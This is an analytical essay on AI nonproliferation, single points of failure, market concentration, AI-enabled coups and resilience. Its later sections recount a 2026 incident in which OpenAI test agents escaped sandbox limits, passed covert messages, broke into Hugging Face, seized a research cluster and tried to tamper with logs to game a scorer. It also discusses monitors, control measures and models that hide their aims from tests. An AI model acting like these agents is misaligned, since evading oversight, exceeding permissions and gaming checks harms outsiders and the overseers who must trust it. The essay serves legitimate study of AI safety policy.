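A board that decides which scientists may use dangerous pathogen data has power over one small field. A government that limited powerful AI to a few companies would affect almost everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warn that nonproliferation creates single points of failure, and their warning combines three arguments:

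- Many applications that rest on one model share its flaws.
- A policy that depends on one barrier collapses when the barrier gives way.
- The few firms and officials who control the technology gain leverage over everyone else.

Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. For example, splitting a dominant AI company in two would reduce its political influence, but if both halves kept selling the same model, their customers would still be exposed to the same flaws.

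### When everyone uses the same model

In the early 2000s Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, so a single flaw in Microsoft's software could expose computers worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms of that decade as the classic example of this danger. In January 2003 the Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which the company had released a patch six months earlier. The worm infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, and put thousands of cash machines out of service.

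The AI equivalent might be a hidden instruction that makes a model ignore its owner. If a thousand companies had built customer-service agents on the same model, a criminal could perfect the instruction on one agent and then use it on the rest.

Suppose ten services each fail on 1% of days. If their faults are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If they all depend on one model and fail only when it does, that chance is 1%.

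| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| A given service is down | 3.65 days a year | 3.65 days a year |
| At least one service is down | 35 days a year | 3.65 days a year |
| At least two are down | 1.6 days a year | 3.65 days a year |
| All ten are down | One day in 10²⁰ | 3.65 days a year |

Even if only a tenth of each service's failures came from a common fault, all ten services would fail together about once every three years.

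The total number of failures is the same in both columns, so a shared fault is worse only if the services can stand in for one another. When one hospital loses its computers, nearby hospitals can take its urgent patients, but not if they have lost theirs too. It would hardly matter whether ten photo-editing apps failed together or at different times.

Variety also has a drawback, because it gives attackers more places to try. Suppose a gang has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given model. If ten companies share a model, the gang has a 10% chance of breaking into all of them. If each company uses a different model, the gang has a 65% chance of breaking into at least one. The average number of break-ins is one either way, but society can recover more easily from scattered break-ins than from ten at once.

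A dominant supplier can also repair a flaw for all its customers at once, though the repair only protects those who install it. In 2004 Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default in a major update, which protected many people who would never have turned it on themselves. Pradhan, an analyst at a defence institute in New Delhi, notes in *The Making of a Mythos* (2026) that Microsoft had patched the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware two months before the 2017 attack. The Indian systems it hit were unpatched or out of date.

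### Whether more suppliers means more variety

Researchers have studied a related problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in hiring and lending. When ten employers each judge applicants in their own imperfect way, a good candidate whom one misjudges may get a job with another, but if all ten use the same algorithm, they all make the same mistake. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer but still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would.

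Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and conclude that it is less of a problem than critics have supposed. Their conclusion concerns decisions about people, and is less reassuring about security, where attackers look for the mistake that everyone shares.

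Buying models from different companies may not provide much variety either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. A government that only counted its suppliers could therefore overestimate how independent their models are.

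*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that how much more often AI models agree than chance would predict depends on how chance is defined. If two models both answer a question incorrectly and choose at random among three wrong answers, they will agree a third of the time. But if one wrong answer is so plausible that 80% of mistaken models choose it, two unrelated models that are both wrong will agree about 66% of the time. A researcher using the one-third baseline would attribute the extra agreement to a flaw the models share, even though it came only from the difficulty of the question. But the agreement is a problem for anyone relying on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, whatever its cause.

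Open release reduces the risk of shared flaws only if people choose different models. If most small companies download the same open-weight model, they share its flaws just as customers of a hosted model do, and repairs may be slower because the developer can't update their copies. Open-source software has had this problem. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, free software for recording what a program does, which developers had built into a huge number of products. Each product needed its own update, and a US government review expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

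### Relying on one barrier

Shared flaws would be dangerous even if nobody stole a model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about brittleness concerns restrictions that fail after society has neglected its other defences.

Suppose a restriction has a 10% chance of failing each year, and so a 41% chance of failing within five years. Suppose also that the capability it restricts would do 100 units of harm to a society with neglected defences and 30 to one with good defences. Over the five years, the expected harm would be 30 units with good defences alone, 41 with the restriction alone, and about 12 with both.

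With these invented figures, the best policy includes a restriction. The argument counts against restrictions only if they cause governments to neglect defences, and there is little evidence that they do. Hospitals left equipment unpatched and governments stored too few masks when no restriction on AI existed to make them complacent. Anthropic combined its restriction on Mythos Preview with a programme of repairs. Still, officials have limited time and money, and tracking chips leaves them less of both for hospitals.

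According to Pradhan, the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April came through Mercor, an Anthropic contractor that hackers had already breached via LiteLLM, a software tool from another supplier. Anthropic could have lost control of who used the model even if its own servers had been perfectly secure.

Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that nobody needs to rely on one barrier. A developer can protect its weights, check its customers and filter their requests, while DNA suppliers screen orders. But a thief who copies the weights gets past both the customer checks and the filters, because they run on the developer's servers, while DNA screening would still work. After a leak, the most important layers are therefore resilience measures such as DNA screening, which don't depend on controlling the model.

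Using one AI model to supervise another can still leave a single point of failure if both make the same mistakes. If two models each miss 5% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% of dangerous requests get past both. If the second model also misses half of the requests that the first one misses, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many. A company that adds a second model as a safeguard should measure how often the two fail on the same requests.

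### How concentrated AI already is

Three sets of figures give a rough idea of the market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates for cloud computing, the rented computers on which most companies run AI. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* covers revenue from language models, and IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese report, covers AI assistants.

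The table also gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, calculated from these shares. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten companies with equal shares score 1,000. US merger guidelines from 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Market in 2026 | Largest shares | Top three together | Index |
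|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing, third quarter | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 61% | About 1,400 |
| Language-model revenue, first quarter | Anthropic 31.4%, OpenAI 29.0% | 72.5% | About 2,100 |
| AI assistants, May | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% | 84.4% | At least 3,000 |

Companies reached these shares in a market with few limits on who could build AI, so nonproliferation did not create the concentration. Licences could make that concentration harder for newcomers to reduce. Revenue also understates the importance of open-weight models because many people download them for free.

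The leading companies do compete. ChatGPT's share was above 50% until January, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly sales in the spring. In cloud computing, Google gained three percentage points in a year and Amazon lost three, but the top three companies' combined share barely moved, from 62% to 61%. These three also build their own models and invest in other AI developers, so a developer may rent its computers from a company that is both its rival and its shareholder.

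### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows how leverage can work in practice. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of links to hostile governments.

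The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California found one of them illegal. The judge wrote that officials wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of what it can do to its product, even if its motives are good. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

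Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon was using its powers as a customer, and nothing in the case limits who may build AI. But a government that also issued licences could make a stronger threat, because it could stop a company from selling to anyone. The US government came close to doing this in June, when its export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models.

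Anthropic had leverage over the Pentagon too. Officials feared that the company might change Claude or stop it from working during an operation, and the majority noted that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour with each new version. Supporters of nonproliferation value hosted models because the developer can change or withdraw them, but that control is a single point of failure for a military that depends on one.

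The Pentagon was able to exclude Claude partly because other companies sold capable models. With only one supplier, the Pentagon would have had more reason to compromise. Having several suppliers protects customers from a company's demands, but it can also make it easier for a powerful customer to punish a company that refuses its demands.

A supporter of nonproliferation could still prefer this arrangement to open release. Officials know where Anthropic is and can inspect or fine it, and Anthropic can take them to court, as it did here. With a downloaded model, officials may never learn who is running it. Anthropic can enforce its ban on mass surveillance only because customers depend on its service. A government that wanted to spy on its citizens could download an open-weight model, and the developer could not stop it.

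That kind of accountability works only if somebody also restrains the regulator. Anthropic complained that it had no chance to respond before the Pentagon excluded it. The majority held that any error was harmless, because Anthropic responded afterwards and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June. The order to remove Claude was three months old by then. A licensing law could require officials to publish their reasons and hear the company before acting, except in a real emergency.

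### Countries outside the circle

Project Glasswing began with mostly American partners. Pradhan objects that a private company was deciding which other private companies could use a tool important to everyone's security, with no law or treaty to hold it accountable. Indian payment companies asked for early access. In April, the White House opposed adding more organisations, reportedly in part because it wanted enough computing power for the government's own use. In June, Anthropic expanded the programme to more than 15 countries, but other countries still depended on decisions made in the United States.

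Countries without access still benefit from some of the work. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, people in Mumbai get the update as soon as people in New York. But Indian banks have built specialised software around their central systems, and American partners have little reason to check that code. Restricted access therefore leaves a country most exposed in the software it builds for itself.

Pradhan sees no easy solution for India. Buying access leaves the country dependent on a seller that might withdraw it. Indian technology firms could work with Glasswing partners such as Microsoft, but the partners would set most of the terms. Replacing foreign software takes years. India's defence ministry began developing its own operating system in 2021, and only a few of the ministry's systems use it. Pradhan thinks Indian-built AI models may be the best compromise, with foreign open-weight models filling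 the gaps.

This is one of the better arguments for open release, because nobody can take back a model that a country has downloaded, though nobody can take one back from a criminal either. Pradhan also thinks that access to Mythos alone would not solve India's problems, since many institutions lack the staff to install the patches they already receive.

### Using AI to seize power

The most extreme version of the political argument is that a small group could use AI to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines this possibility. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, but machines that did the same work might not refuse orders as people sometimes do. In August 1991, for example, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because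 an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities such as advanced hacking or military planning. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so their case rests on reasoning about how coups work.

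Limiting AI to a few companies makes it more likely that one group will have sole use of it. But publishing models would be a weak defence against a ruler with an army of obedient machines. Citizens could use a published model to analyse a government budget or draft a legal complaint, which helps to keep rulers honest in normal times. The model would not give them a government's weapons or data centres. A criminal, however, might need only the model to attack a vulnerable hospital. Wide access could therefore help attackers more than it restrains rulers.

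Controlling how governments use AI would be more direct. A law could prohibit military systems that one person controls, and require the armed forces to buy from several developers so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's models could not affect every system. Courts and legislatures could have their own access to the most capable models without anyone publishing the weights.

### Remedies that do not require open release

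Interoperability means products from different suppliers work with the same systems, so customers can switch between them. A hospital could keep a second model ready in case the first failed. If each model were down on 1% of days, and their failures were unrelated, both would be down on the same day about once in 27 years. The benefit would be much smaller if both ran in the same company's data centres. The hospital would also need to practise switching, because two models rarely respond to instructions in quite the same way.

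In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025), Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University recommends looking at how governments dealt with railways. He argues that cloud companies today, like railways a century ago, control something that other industries need. He says cloud companies have prioritized companies they invested in over start-ups when allocating computing resources. At the start of the 20th century, when railway companies had 90% of the coal market, the states and then the federal government passed laws against discriminatory pricing.

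A similar rule could apply to restricted models. The developer would publish its conditions for access and offer the same terms to every organisation that met them, including those abroad. It could still refuse anyone who posed a danger, but it would have to give a reason that someone could challenge. Published conditions would also let outsiders check that investors got no special treatment. Amazon and Google, for example, were early Glasswing partners and are also investors in Anthropic, though there were good reasons to include them, since so many people use their software.

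If such rules failed, a government could require structural separation, which prevents a company from owning businesses at two levels of an industry. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. The equivalent here would be to bar cloud companies from owning AI developers. This would remove their incentive to favour their own models, but it might also cut off much of the funding for new ones.

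Independent audits could address another of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections, which is that nonproliferation would give only a few companies' researchers the deep access to models that safety research requires. Outside researchers could examine a model's weights on the developer's secure computers, looking for hidden loyalties as well as ordinary flaws. A regulator should choose the auditors, because a company might prefer lenient ones. The regulator should also have them use different methods, since auditors who all ran the same tests would miss the same flaws.

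## When risks cannot be seen early or recovered from

Resilience works only if people can notice trouble and respond to it, and have something left to rebuild. The main objection to relying on it is that the worst AI dangers may meet neither condition. Auditing has a similar limit, because auditors can find a hidden flaw only if it leaves some trace before it does damage.

Two conditions make the objection exact. Let *R* be the time people need to recognise a harm, *S* the time they then need to stop it, and *I* the time from its start until the damage to society becomes irreversible. The timing condition is

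*R* + *S* < *I*

The survival condition is that society can bear the losses it suffers before the response takes effect. Legibility keeps *R* short, and recoverability makes *I* long. Every death is irreversible, so almost any danger would fail a strict version of this test. The test therefore covers only permanent damage to society as a whole, such as losing a large part of the population or every peaceful way to remove a government.

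If harm grows exponentially, being able to absorb more damage is a poor substitute for responding quickly. Suppose damage starts at $1 million and doubles every week, and a country can absorb $1 trillion before the harm becomes permanent. The country has about 20 weeks to recognise the problem and stop it. Doubling the amount it can absorb would add only one week, while detecting the problem two weeks sooner would cut the damage to a quarter.

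### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared anticipation with resilience in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear, and learning from them. Wildavsky generally preferred resilience, because people predict badly and spending on dangers that never arrive leaves less money for those that do. He thought societies become safer by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them.

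Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Engineered pandemics partly fit that description. Nobody knows which virus an attacker would choose, but biologists know which materials the attacker would probably have to buy. Someone who shares his general preference for resilience can therefore still support DNA screening and some limits on pathogen data.

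In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of everyday life and is hard to change. For example, when cars were new in 1900, town planners could have designed streets differently but had little reason to. Planners today know about congestion but have to work around existing cities.

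Collingridge's advice was to choose technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. This is awkward for supporters of open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. However, a country whose hospitals and banks all depend on one hosted model would also find it hard to replace it.

Existential risks, which would destroy humanity or permanently cripple its future, are the extreme case of this problem. People learned to manage fires and road accidents by suffering many of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in a 2002 paper that this method cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it, so societies need foresight and may have to act before they experience the danger directly.

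His argument applies to the final catastrophe, but not necessarily to smaller failures that might come first. Wildavsky's method would fail if the first serious accident were unrecoverable, but it could still work if AI systems caused many limited accidents before they were capable of an unlimited one, provided people noticed those accidents and acted on them.

### Five dangers compared

| Danger | Time to recognise it | Time to respond | Condition that fails |
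|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Hours to weeks | Hours to days | Neither, for society as a whole |
| A fast computer worm | Minutes | Hours to days | Timing, if the worm destroys data |
| An engineered pandemic | Weeks | Months for a vaccine | Timing, and also survival if the disease is deadly enough |
| Slow erosion of democratic institutions | Years | Years | Timing, because people may recognise it too late |
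| An AI system that hides its aims | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly both |

Resilience is best suited to phishing, because a bank can refund a victim who loses their savings, and defenders can use each attack to improve their filters.

In its first minute, the Slammer worm of 2003 doubled its number of infected computers about every 8.5 seconds, too fast for any team of people to organise a response. But Slammer did not damage files, and administrators could remove it from a machine by restarting it. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, made data unrecoverable. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, but only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server that still held a copy of essential records. With a deliberate offline backup, Maersk would not have needed that luck.

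Automation can also speed up the response. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and regulators later added more "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading when prices move too far. A similar rule could disconnect part of a hospital network when files start changing unusually fast. It would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so the hospital would need a way to keep treating patients during a false alarm.

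People start dying from an engineered virus before the response begins. Even the COVID-19 vaccine, which set a speed record, took almost 11 months to develop and authorise. A much deadlier disease could also slow the response, because nurses, lorry drivers and vaccine workers might fall ill or stay at home. The best defences against such a virus work whether or not anybody knows it exists. Better ventilation in a school, for example, removes some of an airborne virus from the air.

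The erosion of democracy can be hard to stop in time, even though it is slower than a pandemic, because it can consist of many small, lawful steps, none of which seems to justify an emergency response. The response also depends on the courts, newspapers and elections that are losing their independence, so *S* grows while people wait. In Poland, the party that took power in 2015 brought much of the judicial system under political control. It lost its majority in 2023, but its successors have struggled to undo the changes, partly because the president could veto their laws. AI could make recovery even harder, because a government that got its labour and revenue from machines would depend less on its citizens.

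An AI system that hides its aims is the hardest of the five, because its own behaviour delays people in recognising the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden aims, and a test catches half of the models that do and never flags an honest one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5%. But if models with hidden aims can usually tell when someone is testing them, and 95% of them pass, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. If the system could also resist being switched off, recognising its aims might not be enough.

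### Whether speculative risks deserve less weight

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a catastrophe of this last kind is the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They explain what they mean by "speculative" with an example that the AI Futures Project quotes at length. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with a 10% estimate of nuclear war within a decade, which mostly reflects events that have yet to happen, so more research would do little to resolve the uncertainty.

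Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, to a possible asteroid strike, because further evidence could reduce the uncertainty. Researchers can test whether real AI systems behave as the case for this risk assumes. Until they do, Narayanan and Kapoor see no sound basis for assigning it a probability. An insurer can count past car crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but an AI forecaster can do neither. They therefore prefer robust policies, along with research and a readiness to change course.

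The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction between speculative risks and others is incoherent. It argues that forecasts of nuclear war are no better founded than forecasts of AI risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed tenfold. A forecaster could start from the rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but nobody would keep to that figure after a leader had announced an attack. New facts could settle either question, for example if we learned whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast but considers this a difference of degree.

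It reads Narayanan and Kapoor as advising governments to give speculative risks less attention, although it concedes that they never explicitly recommend this. It then argues that even if the distinction were coherent, it would not justify such advice, because uncertainty is not evidence of safety, as with COVID-19. It cites the writer Nassim Taleb's warning that governments already underestimate "black swans", rare events that fall outside their models.

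The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about the distinction, but the asteroid example still shows when waiting for research makes sense. Astronomers needed only weeks of observation, and the possible impact was seven years away, so they lost almost nothing by waiting. Waiting for research on hidden aims is reasonable only if researchers can finish, and companies can install safeguards, before anyone builds a system that could cause a catastrophe. This is the same timing condition, applied to research instead of recognition, and nobody knows whether AI meets it.

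Governments can make some decisions without agreeing on a probability, as with masks before the pandemic. Suppose estimates of the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe range from 0.1% to 10%, and a safeguard would remove a hundredth of that risk. The safeguard is worth $1 billion on the lowest estimate and $100 billion on the highest. A monitoring programme that achieved this for $500 million would be worth its cost on every estimate in the range, whereas a restriction costing $50 billion would be worth it only on estimates of 5% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the true risk may be zero, but they don't claim to know that it is.

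Toner limits her argument for adaptation to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against a loss of human control, because societies have long experience with new technologies that put powerful tools into the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than people. Someone can consistently accept her case for resilience against misuse and support strict oversight of the most advanced developers.

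Even on misuse, Toner would not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises. Officials and hospitals might respond quickly enough to any one threat, but they would have to respond to all of them at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face gives the best-documented measurements so far of how long people take to recognise a loss of control. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents mainly responsible ran on an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions, shared what they learned, and searched other organisations' systems for solutions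 to the test.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded a shared server until it failed | OpenAI's security team rebuilt the server, which also erased the messages |
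| 8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI resumed its tests |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network and gained control of a research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

OpenAI's security alert came 68 days after the first message between agents and eight days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The repair in early July shows why the alert took so long. The security team treated the server's failure as an ordinary security problem and fixed the flaws it knew about. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the agents, no longer able to leave messages in files, then used folder names as messages.

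Hugging Face recognised the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, which supports the argument for giving defenders good tools. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected it. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that its own agents were responsible.

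Most of the damage was recoverable, and neither organisation came close to failing the survival condition. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The organisations could cancel credentials and rebuild servers, but they could not make private test data secret again after agents had copied it into a public dataset.

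That result was good partly because the agents were trying to get answers to a test and had no reason to destroy Hugging Face's data. Willison reports that they gained administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. A criminal's agents would have had the same access, and eight days would have been ample time for them to do lasting damage.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, independently examined the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, partly by attempting to tamper with logs. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's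 scoring system did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

The test encouraged persistence. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board in July. Agents kept trying increasingly risky methods when they had no accepted way to give up. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. These refusals are encouraging but gave little protection, since an attack can go ahead even if only some of the agents continue.

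OpenAI has since tried to recognize and respond to such incidents faster. It uses other AI systems to read its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while it works, but it had not applied this monitoring to the tests that led to the breach. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the same incident. For the most serious alerts, staff now have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

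Thirty minutes is a great improvement on eight days, but it is measured only from when a monitor raises an alert. These agents often described what they were doing in plain words. If a model's written reasoning did not reveal its plans, *R* could be much longer while *S* stayed at half an hour.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's response

The incidents led Kapoor and Narayanan, the main defenders of resilience, to revise some of their views. Their essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) discusses the Hugging Face breach and other cases, including an attack by OpenAI agents on a software repository, and looks for a middle ground between two communities.

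AI safety researchers largely see the incidents as failures of alignment, the training of a model to have the aims its developers intend. They expect the problem to grow as models learn to reason covertly. Security specialists mostly blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the specialists that OpenAI protected its systems inadequately and that known methods would have prevented the breach. But the two don't think 30-year-old security practices will be enough as agents improve. They want more investment in control, meaning measures that limit what an AI system can do even if its aims are wrong, such as restricted permissions, isolation and monitoring.

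They identify three areas for that investment:

- Researchers need to develop better ways to control more capable agents.
- Engineers need to turn existing research into tools that companies can readily use.
- Companies need to change how they are organised so that staff actually adopt the tools.

Kapoor and Narayanan see standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier", a phrase they take from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They also want governments to make clear that companies are liable for what their AI agents do. Liability would give a company a reason to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face. It would work less well against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and victims may not survive to sue.

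Kapoor and Narayanan expect companies to achieve more by spending an extra dollar on control than on alignment. They prefer to identify each way an agent outside human control could do damage and defend against it, rather than treat the loss of control as catastrophic in itself. Cyberattacks are the urgent case because agents can carry them out without human help. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that better agents will tip the offence-defence balance towards attackers. They are not certain, but they think the evidence already justifies urgent action, and they want similar investment against biological and military risks.

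This approach makes resilience less dependent on recognising what an AI system is trying to do. A hospital with isolated networks and offline backups has some protection whether the attacker is a criminal, a hostile state or an uncontrolled agent. The approach's weakness is that somebody has to think of each route to disaster. An AI system more capable than the people defending against it might find a route that nobody had listed, which was Thompson's worry about unforeseen abilities.

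Kapoor and Narayanan admit three mistakes in their 2025 essay. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, before wide deployment. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be far better at some things than others, so they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

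The first of these is a larger concession than it may seem, because their original case for resilience relied on harm arising mainly after deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Outsiders could not have prepared for that particular model, and a buffer between a capability reaching the frontier and becoming widely available gives no warning of an accident at the frontier.

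### Whether there will be another warning

Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". Agents that escaped their restrictions became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies. If the pattern continues, society will get the small mistakes that Wildavsky thought it could learn from.

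Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by a member of the team that investigated the breach, describes the incident as a major warning shot that might be the last. It could be the last if agents get better at hiding their actions before companies get better at detecting them. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs were clumsy, but they show that the agents were already trying to hide what they did.

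The known incidents can't settle this, because others may have gone undetected. Founding Fuel's *How rogue AI agents could blindside India* reports that Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, doubts that these are the only ones. Her work on security tests features in incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Investigators would find only clumsy agents if every agent were clumsy, but also if the skilful ones had escaped notice.

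Companies could estimate how many incidents they are missing with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose automatic monitoring finds 20 incidents, an independent audit finds 10, and 5 appear on both lists. Monitoring caught half of the incidents that the audit found, so it may have caught half of all incidents, which would make the total about 40. The two searches together found 25, leaving about 15 undiscovered. The true number could be higher, because an agent that hid well would probably escape both searches, but even a rough minimum would be better than treating the known cases as a complete list.

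Thallam (2026) later sided more firmly with the security specialists, arguing in November in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the models did not outsmart the companies testing them. Thallam argued that the companies ran faulty test environments and that security standards that had existed for years would have prevented the failures. OpenAI's account complicates this argument a little, because its agents used previously unknown flaws. However, OpenAI had connected a service inside the test environment to the internet, and an unknown flaw in that service would have been much less useful without that connection.

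Preventable failures are not necessarily reassuring. OpenAI, one of the world's best-funded AI companies, had monitors that could have caught the agents, but it did not run the monitors on these tests. If a company so well funded skips known precautions, smaller developers with similar models probably will too. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on organisational change more than it supports confidence that existing standards are enough.

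People who fear that AI systems have hidden aims also object that control may work only for a while. The AI Futures Project considers control invaluable early on, when AI is close to human ability, because it gives researchers time to find something better. It compares the later stage to an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer security but still has to worry about its staff's loyalty, because a skilled insider can get around almost any rule. On this view, companies that skimp on alignment work now will have nothing to rely on when control stops working.

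*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, makes a related objection. It says Narayanan and Kapoor may be right in their policy conclusions but are deeply wrong to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It also criticises them for arguing that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. That inference is risky because a gradual change, such as the slow erosion of a democracy, can be harder to recognise than a sudden one. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that control needs more research, which brings them closer to their critics.

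### Preparing for harm that nobody can reverse

Some researchers now plan for the possibility that a loss of control will not end quickly. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit which systems an AI could attack. These limits would not restore control, and they would have to be in place before the uncontrolled AI existed, because *S* would be infinite afterwards.

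Apollo Research also divides loss of control by degree, into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. It warns that society could drift into a "state of vulnerability" long before anything goes badly wrong. A power company might reach that state by giving AI agents more and more access while its engineers forgot how to run the network by hand. No single decision would look dangerous, but each would make the company slower to respond if the agents failed. The company could measure the problem by regularly switching the agents off and timing its staff as they restored normal service.

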